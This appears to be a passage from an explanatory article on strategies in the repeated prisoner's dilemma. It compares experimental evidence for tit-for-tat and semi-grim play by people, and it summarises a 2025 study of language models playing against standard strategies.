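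Romero and Rosokha then treated the moves that these strategies produced as ordinary data. Using Breitmoser's list of candidates, they estimated that semi-grim was one of the most popular strategies, even though nobody had built it. Using a list of fixed strategies, they estimated tit-for-tat's share at 41%, because this method counted many of the randomised strategies as tit-for-tat. The choice of candidates can therefore produce evidence for either randomised or fixed strategies.

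Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reply that building a strategy is a different task from playing. A strategy that plays 20 games in a row spreads its risks over hundreds of rounds, so a person may choose it for reasons that don't apply to a single move. People may also prefer simple strategies because it is easier to work out what they will earn. Romero and Rosokha's own figures lend this some support. The table compares how often their participants cooperated when playing by hand, in the first ten games, and when their strategies played for them, in the last 20:

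| Last round | Tit-for-tat | Semi-grim | By hand | Through strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 100% | 90% | 86% | 79% |
| **Only the opponent defected** | 0% | 30% | 35% | 12% |
| **Only the player defected** | 100% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| **Both defected** | 0% | 10% | 13% | 11% |

When people chose each move by hand, they cooperated almost as often after being exploited as after exploiting their opponent. In the strategies they specified, they cooperated much less often after being exploited. Romero and Rosokha suggest that the change could reflect different incentives, more careful thought or learning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because people always specified their strategies after playing by hand.

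Backhaus and Breitmoser also reanalysed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments in which people played by hand. The model that described the data best had three types of people, with one type who defect and two types of semi-grim players who differ in how often they cooperate in the first round. It fit better than every mixture of fixed strategies they tried, even with the cooperation rates set at 90%, 30% and 10% in advance. They had started with types that could have any probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes, so they could have found a common type resembling reverse tit-for-tat, but they did not.

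A good fit doesn't prove that people intend to randomise, because behaviour also looks random if they change their minds or follow a rule that the model leaves out. Recorded discussions between teammates suggest that many players plan only the first few rounds and then improvise, sometimes in ways that look like tit-for-tat. But the two sides largely agree about memory. Grim trigger and semi-grim both depend on the player's own last move, and even in Romero and Rosokha's final games, people cooperated with a cooperator 79% of the time if they had cooperated themselves and only 45% if they had defected. The four one-step rules leave out the player's own last move, which many people take into account.

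### Language models

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani entered language models in a tournament against 240 standard strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Before every move, the model received the history of the game. The models did at least as well as the best standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat. They tended to open with cooperation, retaliate against defection and sometimes forgive it. Among rules that depend only on the last move, this sounds most like generous tit-for-tat.

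That comparison is loose. Singh and colleagues measure forgiveness as the share of an opponent's defections that a player answers with cooperation, which corresponds to q, but they have no matching measure for p. When an opponent switched from cooperating to defecting mid-game, the models' cooperation fell by only about 20%, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have stopped cooperating one round after the switch. Singh and colleagues also compare the best model with ten people, but they contradict themselves about the result. In their table, the model adjusts to a switch in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but in the introduction they write that the model was slower.

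The prompt told the models they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma, so they could draw on anything they had learned about tit-for-tat in training. Experiments with people usually avoid this problem by giving the two moves neutral names, such as 1 and 2. Researchers could do the same with language models and record how often they cooperate after each of the four outcomes, which would distinguish tit-for-tat from semi-grim play. The study dates from September 2025, and newer models may play differently.
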